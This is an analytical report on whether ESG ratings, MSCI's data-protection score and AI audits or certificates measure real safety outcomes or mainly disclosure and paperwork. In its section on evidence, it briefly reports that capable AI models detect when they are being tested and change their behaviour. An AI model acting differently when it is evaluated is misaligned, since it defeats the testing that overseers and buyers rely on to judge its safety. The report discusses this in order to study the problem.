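# Do ESG Governance Ratings and Third-Party AI Certifications Measure Safety or Disclosure?

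## What ratings, audits and certificates claim, and how to test them

Ratings, audits and certificates let outsiders judge a company whose work they cannot inspect. An investor buys an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating, which scores how a company handles matters such as pollution, working conditions and board oversight. A purchasing department asks a supplier for a certificate. A regulator asks for an auditor's report. Companies that build or sell AI systems now receive ESG ratings, some hold certificates for the way they manage AI, and some legislatures require independent audits. Investors, buyers and regulators want to know whether a company that does well on these assessments goes on to harm fewer people, since it may only have better paperwork.

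Banks, insurers and investment firms often use ESG ratings as a reference when they invest, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which governs ESG raters, and buyers use the ratings to choose suppliers. Certificates can become almost compulsory even when no law requires them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data: large buyers began to demand it of their vendors, and adoption spread down the supply chain. Few of the people who rely on ratings and certificates can check them. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the same paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk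 as good.

### The terms, and who pays

Under the EU regulation, an ESG rating is an opinion or score based on an established method and a defined scale. It may cover the financial risk that environmental or social problems pose to the company, or the harm the company does to others, and raters must disclose which of these they address. The difference matters greatly for safety, because harm costs a company little if the victims cannot sue. Raters choose their own methods, and under the regulation's preamble a rating gives no assurance that a company complies with any standard. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, supervises the raters directly, and its *ESG Rating Providers* gives 2 July 2026 as the start of the regime. Either investors or the rated company pays for the rating.

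*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which someone qualified gathers evidence about an organisation to assure others that its information is accurate, that it meets a standard, or both. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company's published incident count is right without judging whether the count is acceptable. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) separates "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits" and uses "audit" alone for the technological kind. Because usage varies, a buyer who hears that an AI product has been audited has to ask whether anyone tested the product or whether someone reviewed the company's procedures. Brundage and colleagues report that the organisations that assess AI today are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

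*Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a certificate as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates; separate firms called certification bodies audit applicants and decide whether to certify them. Some certificates cover a product, while others cover a management system, which is the way an organisation assigns duties, assesses risks and corrects faults. Every certificate has a scope that lists the products, sites and activities it covers, which may be a single office of a large company.

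ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2011), a since-replaced edition of its rulebook for certification bodies, notes that every audit relies on sampling and so cannot guarantee full conformity. It also acknowledges that a certification body earns its income from the clients it certifies, and calls this "a potential threat to impartiality". ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, quotes the impartiality clause from the 2015 edition. Its guidance accepts even a certification body with a single client, provided that the body manages the conflict in its risk analysis. A certificate does not in itself create a legal guarantee, according to the ISO vocabulary that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces.

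Accreditation is one level above certification. An accreditation body formally recognises that a certification body or laboratory is competent to do particular tasks, according to *Accreditation and certification* on kmu.admin.ch, the Swiss government's small-business portal. The bodies that seek accreditation usually pay the accreditor's fees. The accreditor checks the certifier and the certifier checks the company, and neither check requires counting injuries.

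Assurance is the broadest of these words. Under the IAASB's standard for accountants, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a practitioner gathers evidence to raise other people's confidence in a piece of information. "Reasonable" assurance means that the practitioner has cut the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. "Limited" assurance leaves more risk, and the practitioner reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement. The company that produced the information commonly hires the practitioner. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, uses the word more loosely, for any way of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, including checks a developer runs on itself. The department counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024,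 worth about £1.01 billion in gross value added.

Auditors use the term "expectations gap" when the public takes these words to mean more than they do. For example, people tend to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although the auditor's mandate was narrower.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers medical questions, and its annual report mentions a plan for incidents in which the chatbot gives dangerous advice. That statement is disclosure, which is what a company tells the public about itself, whether or not anyone has checked it. Writing it takes almost no effort. Even honest disclosure has limits, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest. Brundage and colleagues give this as their main reason for thinking that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust.

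Now an auditor visits, reads the plan, confirms that the manager it names still works there, and checks records of the last two incidents to see whether staff followed it. This is process evidence, which shows that a policy, role or control exists and that people use it. It is stronger evidence than the sentence in the annual report, but the plan itself could still be bad.

A drill goes further than a review of documents because it measures tested performance, which is behaviour under conditions that an evaluator has set up. For example, on a Sunday night an evaluator makes a test copy of the chatbot recommend a fatal dose and times how long staff take to shut the system off. The plan allows fifteen minutes, but they take two hours. A drill can expose faults that reading documents would not, but staff will do better if they know its date. AI systems pose a similar problem. Papakonstantinou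 and colleagues point out that the most capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

The safety outcome is how often and how severely the chatbot harms people over the following years, relative to how much it is used. A chatbot with ten harmful incidents in 100 million conversations has a rate of 0.1 per million, while a rival with four incidents in 10 million has a rate of 0.4, so the first is safer despite having more incidents. A good incident plan can also improve safety without preventing any incidents. For example, it may cut each one from two hours to fifteen minutes, so that fewer people are exposed.

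Existing AI instruments mostly stop short of this last kind of evidence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten of them, ranging from the EU's AI Act to a voluntary Swiss label. For impact, they rated eight "partial" and two "none", and gave no "strong" ratings. One of the two rated "none" was ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI. However, by outcomes the researchers largely mean proof that a system benefits people, rather than proof that it harms fewer of them. They are also arguing for a new kind of certification, which may have affected their scoring. Still, their distinction between a model's outputs in controlled tests and its effects in the world applies to harms as well as benefits.

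### Predicting harm and preventing it

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts the later result that people take it to indicate. An AI safety certificate has predictive validity if certified companies go on to cause less harm per unit of use than uncertified ones. That would make the certificate informative, but it would not show that certification had prevented any harm.

Imagine that 4% of uncertified firms have a serious incident each year and only 1% of certified firms do. Perhaps the certified firms were careful to begin with, would have had a rate of 1% anyway, and applied because they knew they would pass. The whole gap of three percentage points is then a selection effect, a difference that existed before certification. Or perhaps those firms would have had a rate of 2%, and preparing for the audit led them to fix things that brought it down to 1%. In that case two points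 are selection and one point is a treatment effect, a change that certification itself caused. The published figures look identical in both cases:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{selection effect} + \text{treatment effect}$$

The two can also cancel out. If firms seek certificates mainly after a scandal, certification might halve their incident rate from 4% to 2%, which only matches the rate uncertified firms had all along. A simple comparison would then show no difference between the groups, even though certification had a large benefit.

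The best way to separate the two effects is to choose by lottery which firms undergo certification, because chance then evens out the differences that existed beforehand. Such lotteries are rare. The next best method is to track firms before and after certification and compare their change with that of similar firms that never sought a certificate. Without that comparison group, the results can mislead badly, because a firm that applies after an unusually bad year will probably improve with or without the certificate.

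A pure selection effect is enough for a hospital choosing between two chatbots, because it wants the safer supplier and has no reason to care why it is safer. The certificate is a useful signal even if obtaining it has made no company safer, and total harm could fall if enough customers switch to certified suppliers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rest much of their case on this, drawing on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad discount every seller's claims. The signal works only while careless firms find the certificate harder to get than careful firms do. Once any company can pass by writing the right documents, the certificate no longer distinguishes between them. If a lawmaker makes certification compulsory, customers have no uncertified firms to avoid, so the benefit has to come from the treatment effect, in which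 certification itself makes firms safer.

### When honest companies look worse

All these comparisons need a count of harm, which often comes from the companies themselves. Suppose two firms have the same number of users. The first causes ten incidents and publishes nine, while the second causes thirty and publishes six. Anyone working from public reports will rank the second firm as safer, although it caused three times as many incidents. This reporting bias arises because the public count is the true number of incidents multiplied by the share that becomes known, and that share differs from firm to firm.

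Incentives discourage candid disclosure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk. Brundage and colleagues add that press backlash against reported incidents could lead developers to obscure safety information and outside assessors to soften their conclusions.

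Certification can make the distortion worse. Management-system audits typically push a company to log its incidents, so the recorded number may rise in the year after certification while actual harm falls. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using records the company does not control, such as court filings, hospital data or police reports. Deaths are also harder to hide than near misses, so the most severe outcomes are the most trustworthy to count, although they are also the rarest.

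### How many companies a test needs

Rarity is an arithmetical problem. Suppose that 2% of uncertified firms have a serious incident in a given year and that certification halves this to 1%, which would be an excellent result for any safety measure. Suppose too that a lottery has removed selection effects and that nobody hides anything. By the usual convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (a two-sided test at the 5% level). The number of firms needed in each group is then approximately

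$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the answer is about 2,300 firms per group, or 4,600 in all. Those 4,600 firms would have around 69 incidents between them in the year, 46 in one group and 23 in the other, and the whole finding would hang on that difference. More common incidents make the task easier:

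| Yearly incident rate without certification | Rate with certification | Firms needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 50% | 25% | about 55 |

Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose there are ten, five with a certificate and five without. At the rates in the first row, there is an 86% chance that none of the ten has a serious incident in a given year, and collecting 2,300 firm-years per group would take about 460 years. Even at the rates in the last row, ten companies are far too few. A single year's results would pass the 5% test (using Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers) only if something like four of the five uncertified developers had an incident and none of the certified ones did.

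So a study that compares frontier developers and finds no benefit from certification would be very weak evidence against certification, and a clean record at a certified developer is equally weak evidence for it. Researchers can instead count something more common than serious incidents, such as harmful responses per million conversations, if they have reason to think that the common and serious events share causes. They can also compare many products, sites or vehicles within a few companies, though units from the same company tend to fail together and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent units would. Or they can study industries with decades of injury records from thousands of certified and uncertified firms.

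## How an ESG rating is built: MSCI's score for data protection

ESG raters score thousands of companies, enough for statistical tests that would be impossible with a handful of frontier developers. MSCI, a New York financial-data firm that MIT Sloan describes as the largest of these raters, covers about 9,000 companies. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, a working paper, compared five major ratings and found that only MSCI's could explain which companies American funds with an ESG mandate hold. These funds cut their stakes substantially after a downgrade, but took up to two years to do so. The researchers interpret the delay as a sign that fund managers use the ratings mainly to comply with their mandates, and less as new information about the companies.

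Data protection is only one part of the rating. It is useful to examine because most AI companies handle personal data and MSCI has published the numbers for an example.

### Risk to the company

In a May 2026 blog post, MSCI (2026) wrote that its ratings have "one purpose", which is to show how well a company can withstand the ESG risks that could hurt its finances. Harm to other people matters only to the extent that it may cost the company money. The methodology that MSCI (2024) published for its "Privacy & Data Security" score names four kinds of risk to the company: lost revenue and legal costs after a breach, damage to reputation, the loss of a market to new regulation, and higher compliance costs. If a patient's medical records end up for sale, this matters under the methodology only as a possible lawsuit or source of bad publicity, and hardly at all if the leak cannot be traced to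 the company.

### From indicators to a letter

MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) describes how MSCI sorts companies into 163 sub-industries and grades each company on two to seven environmental and social "key issues" from a menu of 27. MSCI typically proposes adding an issue when a sub-industry ranks in the top fifth for the damage its activities do in that area. For health and safety, it uses injury and death statistics, such as 0.45 deaths per 1,000 employees in underground coal mines and 0.13 in surface mines. Counts of actual harm therefore help determine which issues a company is graded on, but they cover the whole industry rather than the individual company.

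Each key issue typically makes up 5% to 30% of a company's rating. MSCI gives the most weight to issues where the industry does a lot of damage and where it expects the financial consequences within two years. Corporate governance, which includes board independence, executive pay and business ethics, makes up at least 33% of every company's rating.

On each risk issue the company receives two scores from 0 to 10. The exposure score reflects how much risk its business and locations bring, and the management score reflects how well it appears to handle that risk. For data protection, the 2024 formula for exposure was

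$$\text{Exposure} = (\text{Business} \times \text{Company}) \times [1 + 0.1 \times (\text{Geography} - 5)]$$

Half of the business score is based on how sensitive the industry's data is, and the other half on how often the industry has breaches, relative to its sales, and what each stolen record costs. The company factor is 1 for a firm that collects personal data and 0.5 for one that does not. The geography score covers privacy laws and breaches in the countries where the company earns its revenue, and it can raise or lower exposure by up to half. A data-collecting company with a business score of 8.5 and a middling geography score of 5 has an exposure of 8.5.

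The breach frequency in this formula measures outcomes, because it counts incidents relative to the amount of business. But it is calculated for the whole industry, so a company that has never lost a record gets the same figure as a rival that loses some every year, if they do the same business in the same places.

To obtain the management score, MSCI averages a set of indicators of policy and practice and then subtracts up to 5 points for controversies, its term for reported incidents, lawsuits and scandals. It combines the two scores as follows:

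$$\text{Key Issue Score} = 7 - (\max(\text{Exposure}, 2) - \text{Management})$$

MSCI keeps the result between 0 and 10. A company whose management score equals its exposure gets a 7, and it needs one more point of management for each extra point of exposure to keep that score. At an exposure of 2 or less, a company with no data-protection measures gets a 5, and one with a management score of 5 gets a 10. At an exposure of 8.5, a company with a perfect management score gets only 8.5.

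MSCI then takes a weighted average of the key issue scores and the governance score, and rescales it from 0 to 10 based on the range of scores in the company's industry. It divides that scale into seven equal bands, from CCC at the bottom to AAA at the top. For a company with a weighted average of 6, industry benchmarks of 3 to 7 give an adjusted score of 7.5, which is an AA. Benchmarks of 4 to 8 give 5.0, which is a BBB, two grades lower for the same conduct. The letter therefore cannot show whether an industry as a whole is dangerous. If every company in it became equally careless, the benchmarks would eventually fall too, and the letters would hardly change.

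### A worked example

In a February 2026 presentation to clients and rated companies, MSCI (2026) used an American consumer electronics company to show how indicators feed into a rating. The values in the example are illustrative. MSCI draws its information on company practices from public disclosures.

| Indicator | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of security certifications | 7.5% | 10 |
| Data protection programmes for suppliers and partners | 7.5% | 5 |
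| Privacy-enhancing technologies and initiatives | 7.5% | 10 |
| Consent policy for secondary uses of data | 7.5% | 10 |
| Scope of employee training | 11.7% | 10 |
| Responsibility for privacy and data security | 11.7% | 10 |
| Frequency of information-security audits | 11.7% | 10 |
| Scope of data protection policy | 11.7% | 10 |
| Consumers' rights over their data | 11.7% | 10 |
| Measures to address data breaches | 11.7% | 5 |

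The company loses points only for its supplier programmes and its breach measures, so its weighted average is about 9.0. MSCI subtracts 1.3 for controversies. Under the 2024 rules that was the deduction for a "moderate" controversy that analysts judged to reveal a structural problem in the company's risk management. The management score is therefore 7.7, and with an exposure of 8.5 the result is

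$$7 - (8.5 - 7.7) = 6.2$$

Changing one input at a time shows how much each kind of evidence counts:

| Change to the example | Management | Key Issue Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Security certification scores 0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Breach measures score 10 instead of 5 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| No controversies | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Maximum controversy deduction of 5 points | 4.0 | 2.5 |

A bad enough scandal affects the data protection score more than any single policy does, so the score is more than a count of documents. The effect on the final letter is smaller. If data protection carries 15% of the rating and the industry's benchmarks are four points apart before MSCI rescales them, the fall from 6.2 to 2.5 lowers the final score by about 1.4 points, almost exactly one letter grade. Losing the certificate lowers it by about a fifth of a grade.

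### What the evidence behind the score is worth

None of the ten indicators counts lost records or affected customers. Most describe processes, such as training or breach handling, which MSCI learns about from what companies publish. Most of the score therefore reflects what companies disclose about their processes. MSCI's *Procedures of Engagement with Rated Items* confirms that its analysts do not make on-site visits. Companies can review the data MSCI holds on them and send corrections, which helps remove mistakes but also gives them another chance to argue their case. For breach measures, the 2024 methodology distinguishes plans that are proactive, reactive or limited in scope. An analyst can judge this from a published description, but cannot tell from it whether the staff on duty during a breach would be able to carry out the plan.

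Certificates are a partial exception, because they normally mean that an outside auditor has checked something. Under the 2024 methodology, a company reached best practice on this indicator when more than 80% of its own operations held a widely recognised certification. MSCI's examples include ISO 27001, the international management-system standard for information security, SOC 2, and TRUSTe, a privacy seal. In the worked example, the certificate is worth 0.75 points. An investor who sees a good rating and an ISO 27001 certificate may take them for two independent signs of good security, although the rating is partly based on the certificate. If the certificate is a poor guide to security, that part of the rating is too.

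Controversy cases add evidence that the company did not write itself. They are meant to capture a company's impact on society and the environment (*Controversies and Global Norms Methodology*, MSCI, April 2026), which brings them closer to safety than anything else in the rating. Analysts grade each case by the nature and scale of the harm. However, they rely on public allegations from vetted sources and do not fact-check them, so a breach that nobody reports does not lower the company's score. MSCI's example of the widest scale of harm is an incident that affects 1,000 or more people, regardless of how many customers the company has.

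In other parts of the rating, a company with a very poor record can also score higher by not disclosing it. Under the 2024 rules, a company that published no injury or death rates received 3 out of 10 for its safety performance, while a company that reported the worst figures in its industry received 0. MSCI explained that it did not want to penalise small firms, or firms in countries where such reporting is new, too heavily for a lack of disclosure, which is a reasonable aim for a global rating.

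None of the eleven representative indicators for data protection in MSCI's 2024 methodology, or of the ten in the 2026 example, concerns AI. None of MSCI's 33 key issues in 2024, including those on governance, was about AI either. An AI developer could earn full marks for privacy training and consent policies, but none of these indicators would measure whether its models give dangerous advice.

### Version 5.0

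MSCI retired its version 4 rating methodologies by 23 March 2026, when version 5.0 of the model took effect. According to MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026), the new version has a standard way of scoring quantitative performance data, based on both a company's level and its trend. This method applies to ten key issues, including health and safety, carbon emissions, and product safety and quality, but not to data protection. Where the data are injury counts, it moves the rating closer to measuring outcomes. MSCI also added, removed and regrouped indicators across the model and gave them individual weights, whereas version 4 had weighted them equally within each category. The model history mentions no change that concerns AI, though it does not list the new indicators individually.

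MSCI has also changed how it counts controversies, and the deduction now depends on how severe a case is, whether it is ongoing, and how directly the company was involved. In a guide to the planned update, MSCI (2025) said it aimed to reduce the impact of "indirect and concluded" controversies. This is sensible for forecasting financial trouble, because a settled lawsuit is unlikely to cost the company much more. But it makes the score less informative as a record of harm, since the people the company injured remain injured after it settles.

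The treatment of indirect cases could matter a great deal for AI, because MSCI's controversies methodology usually classes a company's involvement as indirect when third parties cause the harm by misusing its products. If criminals use a company's chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the case would probably be classed as indirect. So might many of the misuse harms that most worry AI safety researchers. On MSCI's separate scale for controversies, where 0 is worst, a severe case scores 1 if it is ongoing and direct but 4 if it is concluded and indirect, the same as a moderate case that is ongoing and direct.

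Before the launch, MSCI simulated the update and found that about 37% of companies would receive a different letter rating. Changes to the model accounted for 26 of those 37 percentage points, so about a quarter of all companies would move up or down without having done anything differently. New data accounted for the other 11 points. Most of the affected companies would move by a single grade.

### Two other designs

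Sustainalytics, a rater owned by the investment-research firm Morningstar, also starts from exposure and management but uses them to calculate what it calls "unmanaged risk". Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) gives the example of a company with an exposure of 8.1 on one issue. Sustainalytics treats 90% of that exposure, or 7.3 points, as manageable. The company's management score is 31.9%, so it manages 2.3 of those points, and its unmanaged risk is 8.1 − 2.3 = 5.8. Perfect management would still leave 0.8. Sustainalytics adds up the unmanaged risk for all issues, and a lower total is better.

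Sustainalytics does not grade companies against their industry, so an investor can compare a bank directly with an oil company, and the ratings reflect the dangers of a whole industry. The rating otherwise has much in common with MSCI's. It measures risk to the company's economic value. Its management indicators include policies and certifications. On one of them, a company scores 100 for a "very strong" environmental policy and 0 if there is no evidence of any policy. Sustainalytics also uses some outcome figures, such as carbon emissions, and marks companies down for controversial events.

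ISS STOXX, another supplier of data to investors, sells a score that is explicitly about disclosure. Its *E&S Disclosure QualityScore* covers 368 environmental and social factors, of which about 250 apply to any one industry group. Analysts check what a company has published in its filings, reports, policies and website, and they do not fill gaps with estimates. The company then receives a rank from 1 to 10 within its industry group, with 1 for the most transparent tenth. A mining company that fully discloses a very poor accident record could rank better than a safer one that publishes little. The score does not measure safety, but it may be more useful than a broader rating to an investor who wants to know which companies are candid.

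### Why raters disagree

ESG raters disagree enough to suggest that their ratings don't measure one well-defined thing. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) compared six raters, including MSCI and Sustainalytics, and sorted their indicators into common categories to find the sources of disagreement. Measurement, where raters assess the same topic and reach different results, accounted for 56% of it. Differences in scope, meaning which topics a rater includes, accounted for 38%, and differences in weight for 6%.

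Data protection can illustrate all three differences. Raters differ in scope if one includes it for carmakers and another leaves it out. They differ in weight if both include it but one gives it 10% of the total and the other 20%. They differ in measurement if both give it 15% but one counts certificates and the other counts breaches. A company with many of both would then score well with the first rater and badly with the second.

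An investor can correct for differences in weights with a spreadsheet, and for differences in scope by choosing a rater that covers the right topics. Differences in measurement are harder to correct. When two raters give a company opposite marks for data protection, either at least one is measuring it badly or they define it differently, and the scores don't show which. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influences the marks it gives in particular categories. For instance, an analyst who admires a company's climate policy may rate its privacy record more generously.

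Raters disagree partly because ESG is so broad. *The Market for ESG Ratings*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that credit ratings measure a single dimension, while ESG covers many topics that may be unrelated, and each rater has to decide where to focus. Because raters disagree, a finding about one rater's scores, good or bad, may not hold for another's. One of the six could still be right, so the disagreement does not prove that every rating is worthless.

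### The dispute over MSCI's committee

MSCI's letter ratings do not always follow from the calculated scores, because a committee reviews proposed changes in predefined cases. *The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings* (2026), a working paper by Florian Berg, Jess Cornaggia, Cristian Foroni and Francesco Tripoli, presents evidence that MSCI held ratings steady when the underlying data justified a change. According to MIT Sloan, where Berg works, the researchers found that companies' scores cluster just short of the thresholds where the letter would change. They suggest that MSCI wanted to stay close to its competitors' ratings and spare investors the cost of adjusting their portfolios.

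MSCI rejects this, saying that the researchers could not fully reproduce its scores for the period they studied, 2014 to 2022, and ignored a change of method in 2020. It adds that its analysts have no access to competitors' scores and that at least 25% of its ratings change every year. MSCI also published the distribution of its current scores, which shows no systematic bunching near the thresholds.

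The most serious objection concerns reproducing the scores. If the researchers detect committee decisions by comparing MSCI's published scores with their own recalculation, any error in the recalculation will look like an override. But bunching can be seen in the published scores without any recalculation, and the smooth distribution MSCI cites in reply is from April 2026, after version 5.0 took effect. MSCI also writes that where "historical patterns occurred" it dealt with them through updates to its method, which comes close to conceding that some did occur. The annual turnover does not rule out committee intervention either, because a quarter of ratings can change while the committee blocks changes to others. MSCI discloses committee adjustments and gives clients the unadjusted scores, so an independent researcher with access to those scores could probably resolve much of the dispute.

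In Version 5.0, MSCI put a buffer of 0.1 points around each rating threshold, which delays some rating changes. For example, a company rated AAA keeps that rating until its score falls below 8.471, even though the AAA threshold is 8.571. In simulations, the buffer cut the turnover of borderline ratings by about 5%. This stability will suit investors who dislike trading, but people who use the rating as a warning will sometimes get that warning late.

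### What EU law requires of raters

The EU's regulation of ESG raters deals mainly with transparency and conflicts of interest. Raters that operate in the EU generally need authorisation from ESMA. They must state which kind of risk a rating addresses, publish information about their methods and data sources, and keep their rating work separate from consulting and certain other businesses. The regulation also sets requirements for how raters handle data, which MSCI's *Data Quality Controls and Data Updates Policy* (2026) addresses.

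An ESG rater can comply with the EU's ESG ratings regulation without showing that the companies it grades AAA go on to lose fewer records or injure fewer people than those it grades CCC. The regulation requires a rater's method to be rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification, but it bars ESMA and other public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methods. The EU's older rules for credit raters do require agencies to validate their methods against historical experience, including by back-testing.

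## ESG ratings tested against later pollution, lawsuits and bad news

Raters rarely publish systematic evidence for their claims about their ratings, according to *ESG Ratings*, a Stanford review by Larcker, Pomorski and colleagues (2022). Academics have therefore done most of the testing, usually by checking whether companies rated highly in one year caused less trouble in later years. Many tests concern pollution, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has decades of records on violations, fines and toxic releases. Companies report the releases themselves, but the EPA audits the figures, and false reports can bring criminal penalties.

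A fair test should use the scores investors saw at the time. Refinitiv, another large rater, changed its method in 2020 and rewrote its old scores to match. Larcker and colleagues describe research by Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, who found that the shares of highly rated companies had outperformed under the rewritten scores but not under the original ones.

### Concerns and strengths

KLD, an American rater that later became part of MSCI, gave each company up to seven marks for environmental "concerns", such as hazardous waste or regulatory problems, and up to seven for "strengths", such as recycling or pollution prevention. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, compared these marks with the records of 588 large American companies from 1991 to 2003. They first tested whether the marks predicted emissions, penalties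 and spills among companies of similar size in the same industry. They then added each company's earlier record to the model to test whether the marks improved on a forecast from that record alone.

| Outcome | Sample average | With one more concern | With one more concern, allowing for past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | – | almost three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties per year | $2,040 | 69% higher | 50% higher |
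| Number of penalties per year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

Most of the link with emissions disappeared once the model included past emissions, so KLD's concerns mainly reflected heavy polluters' tendency to keep polluting. The emissions result is also only partly a forecast. Because the EPA publishes emissions data two years late, the study matched each rating with emissions from the same year. For penalties and spills, the ratings came two years earlier and more of the link remained, but the effects were small, since a 50% rise in penalties is only about $1,000.

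Strengths had no large or statistically significant relationship with any of these outcomes. But when the researchers tested the marks one by one, they found that companies with a strength in "communications" later paid lower penalties. *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Ratings Predict Corporate Social Performance?*, an earlier abstract of the same research, also reports that scores from Innovest did not accurately predict the outcomes. MSCI's current rating developed from Innovest's.

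KLD also overlooked many of the worst polluters. Chatterji and colleagues identified 32 companies in the top 3% for toxic emissions relative to sales, and KLD had flagged only 53% of them for substantial emissions. It flagged 81% of the top 3% for total emissions, but harm relative to the amount of activity is the better measure of safety.

### Eight environmental ratings compared

Marshall, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *"E" Ratings and Negative Environmental Performance*, ran a broader test on listed American companies. They took environmental scores from eight sources, including MSCI, Sustainalytics, ISS, Bloomberg and KLD, each covering about 7,600 to 28,800 company-years. They used the scores to try to forecast whether the EPA would take enforcement action against a company, whether anyone would sue it over the environment, and how many pounds of toxic chemicals it would release.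 Enforcement occurred in 2% of all company-years and lawsuits in 0.8%.

The researchers tested eight ratings against three outcomes over one year and five years, making 48 forecasts. After they controlled for industry, size and other company characteristics, five forecasts were statistically significant at the 10% level. In two of those five, the better-rated companies released more toxic chemicals. Ratings with no predictive value would produce about five significant results by chance. The ratings were no more accurate for companies with a history of pollution, or for large companies, which tend to disclose more.

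A company's own enforcement record, which is free and public, predicted later enforcement much better than eight commercial ratings did. Companies with at least one past EPA case were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to face enforcement in the following year, depending on which rater's companies the researchers examined. Part of this gap may exist because inspectors have good reason to return to known offenders.

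Large downgrades appeared more useful than the ratings themselves. Marshall and colleagues looked at the tenth of companies whose scores had worsened most in a year, and concluded that such downgrades by KLD, Sustainalytics, RepRisk and Trucost were informative about later harm. RepRisk is a Zurich firm that scores companies on reported incidents, and Trucost measures carbon emissions relative to revenue.

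The results for upgrades weaken that conclusion. After a large KLD downgrade, a company was 4.3 percentage points more likely to face EPA enforcement the next year, but after a large KLD upgrade it was 4.5 points more likely. At least half of all KLD scores in the data are zero, so a large change in either direction may only mean that the company had enough environmental activity for the rater to notice. For RepRisk and Trucost, the working paper prints identical estimates for upgrades and downgrades, to the third decimal place. This is probably an error, which makes those two results hard to rely on.

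Sustainalytics ratings support the claim better. Large downgrades preceded a rise of 0.9 percentage points in the chance of an environmental lawsuit the next year, while large upgrades did not. ISS downgrades showed a similar pattern for lawsuits over five years. MSCI downgrades did not predict pollution, lawsuits or bad news over either one year or five.

### What happens when a rater changes the weights

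Companies can write new policies quickly, which may help explain why scores that reward policies forecast so little. Sustainalytics scored each company from 0 to 100 on dozens of criteria and gave each criterion a weight. In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) studied what happened to 300 companies when Sustainalytics changed those weights between 2009 and 2019. Raising a criterion's weight automatically changes a company's overall rating, but there is no obvious reason for the company's score on that criterion to change.

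When Sustainalytics increased the weight of a criterion, companies' scores on it rose in the same month. An increase of one standard deviation (1.33 percentage points) came with a rise of 1.2 points in the score. Scores did not fall when Sustainalytics reduced a weight. The effect was strongest for criteria that measure "preparedness", many of which depend on whether a company has a policy on a subject such as human rights or money laundering. Sustainalytics sends companies a draft report for comment before it publishes a rating, and the researchers think companies use this step to argue for higher scores on criteria that have just gained weight.

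To check whether companies had improved, the researchers split each score into the part explained by the weights and the rest. Neither part predicted fewer harmful incidents in the news over the next 12 months. The weight-driven part also predicted almost nothing about toxic chemicals over the next two years. Its largest significant effect was a reduction of about 0.005 standard deviations in transfers of chemicals to other sites.

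Sustainalytics may also have rewritten some criteria when it changed their weights. Cornaggia and Cornaggia respond that this would make scores more volatile but would not explain why they rose. That is reasonable, but a rater could make a criterion more lenient while giving it more weight, and the study's data cannot fully rule this out. The sample also ends just before Sustainalytics moved to its current method, which is based on unmanaged risk.

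### Lawsuits against Chinese companies

*The Retrospective and Predictive Effectiveness of ESG Ratings* (2025) is more favourable to the ratings. It compares scores from the Chinese rater SynTao Green Finance with court cases involving the 300 companies in a leading Chinese share index, from 2016 to 2020. A score one point higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with about 5.5% fewer court judgments in which the company was a defendant the next year, and about 4.6% fewer court cases of all kinds. Higher scores also predicted less money at stake in cases against the company. They did not predict the share of a company's litigation, by number of judgments or by value, in which it was the defendant.

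The researchers used SynTao's risk exposure score, in which SynTao gives heavy weight to past negative events, but their forecasting model does not include earlier lawsuits. A company that customers sue every year would therefore get a low score and then be sued again, even if SynTao had no insight into its future. Chatterji and colleagues addressed this problem by adding the past record to their model, and doing the same here would show whether SynTao's score improves on a simple count of old cases. As it stands, the result suggests that a score based partly on past trouble can identify companies likely to have more of it, which is useful to a buyer who has no time to search court records.

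### News as a test of ratings

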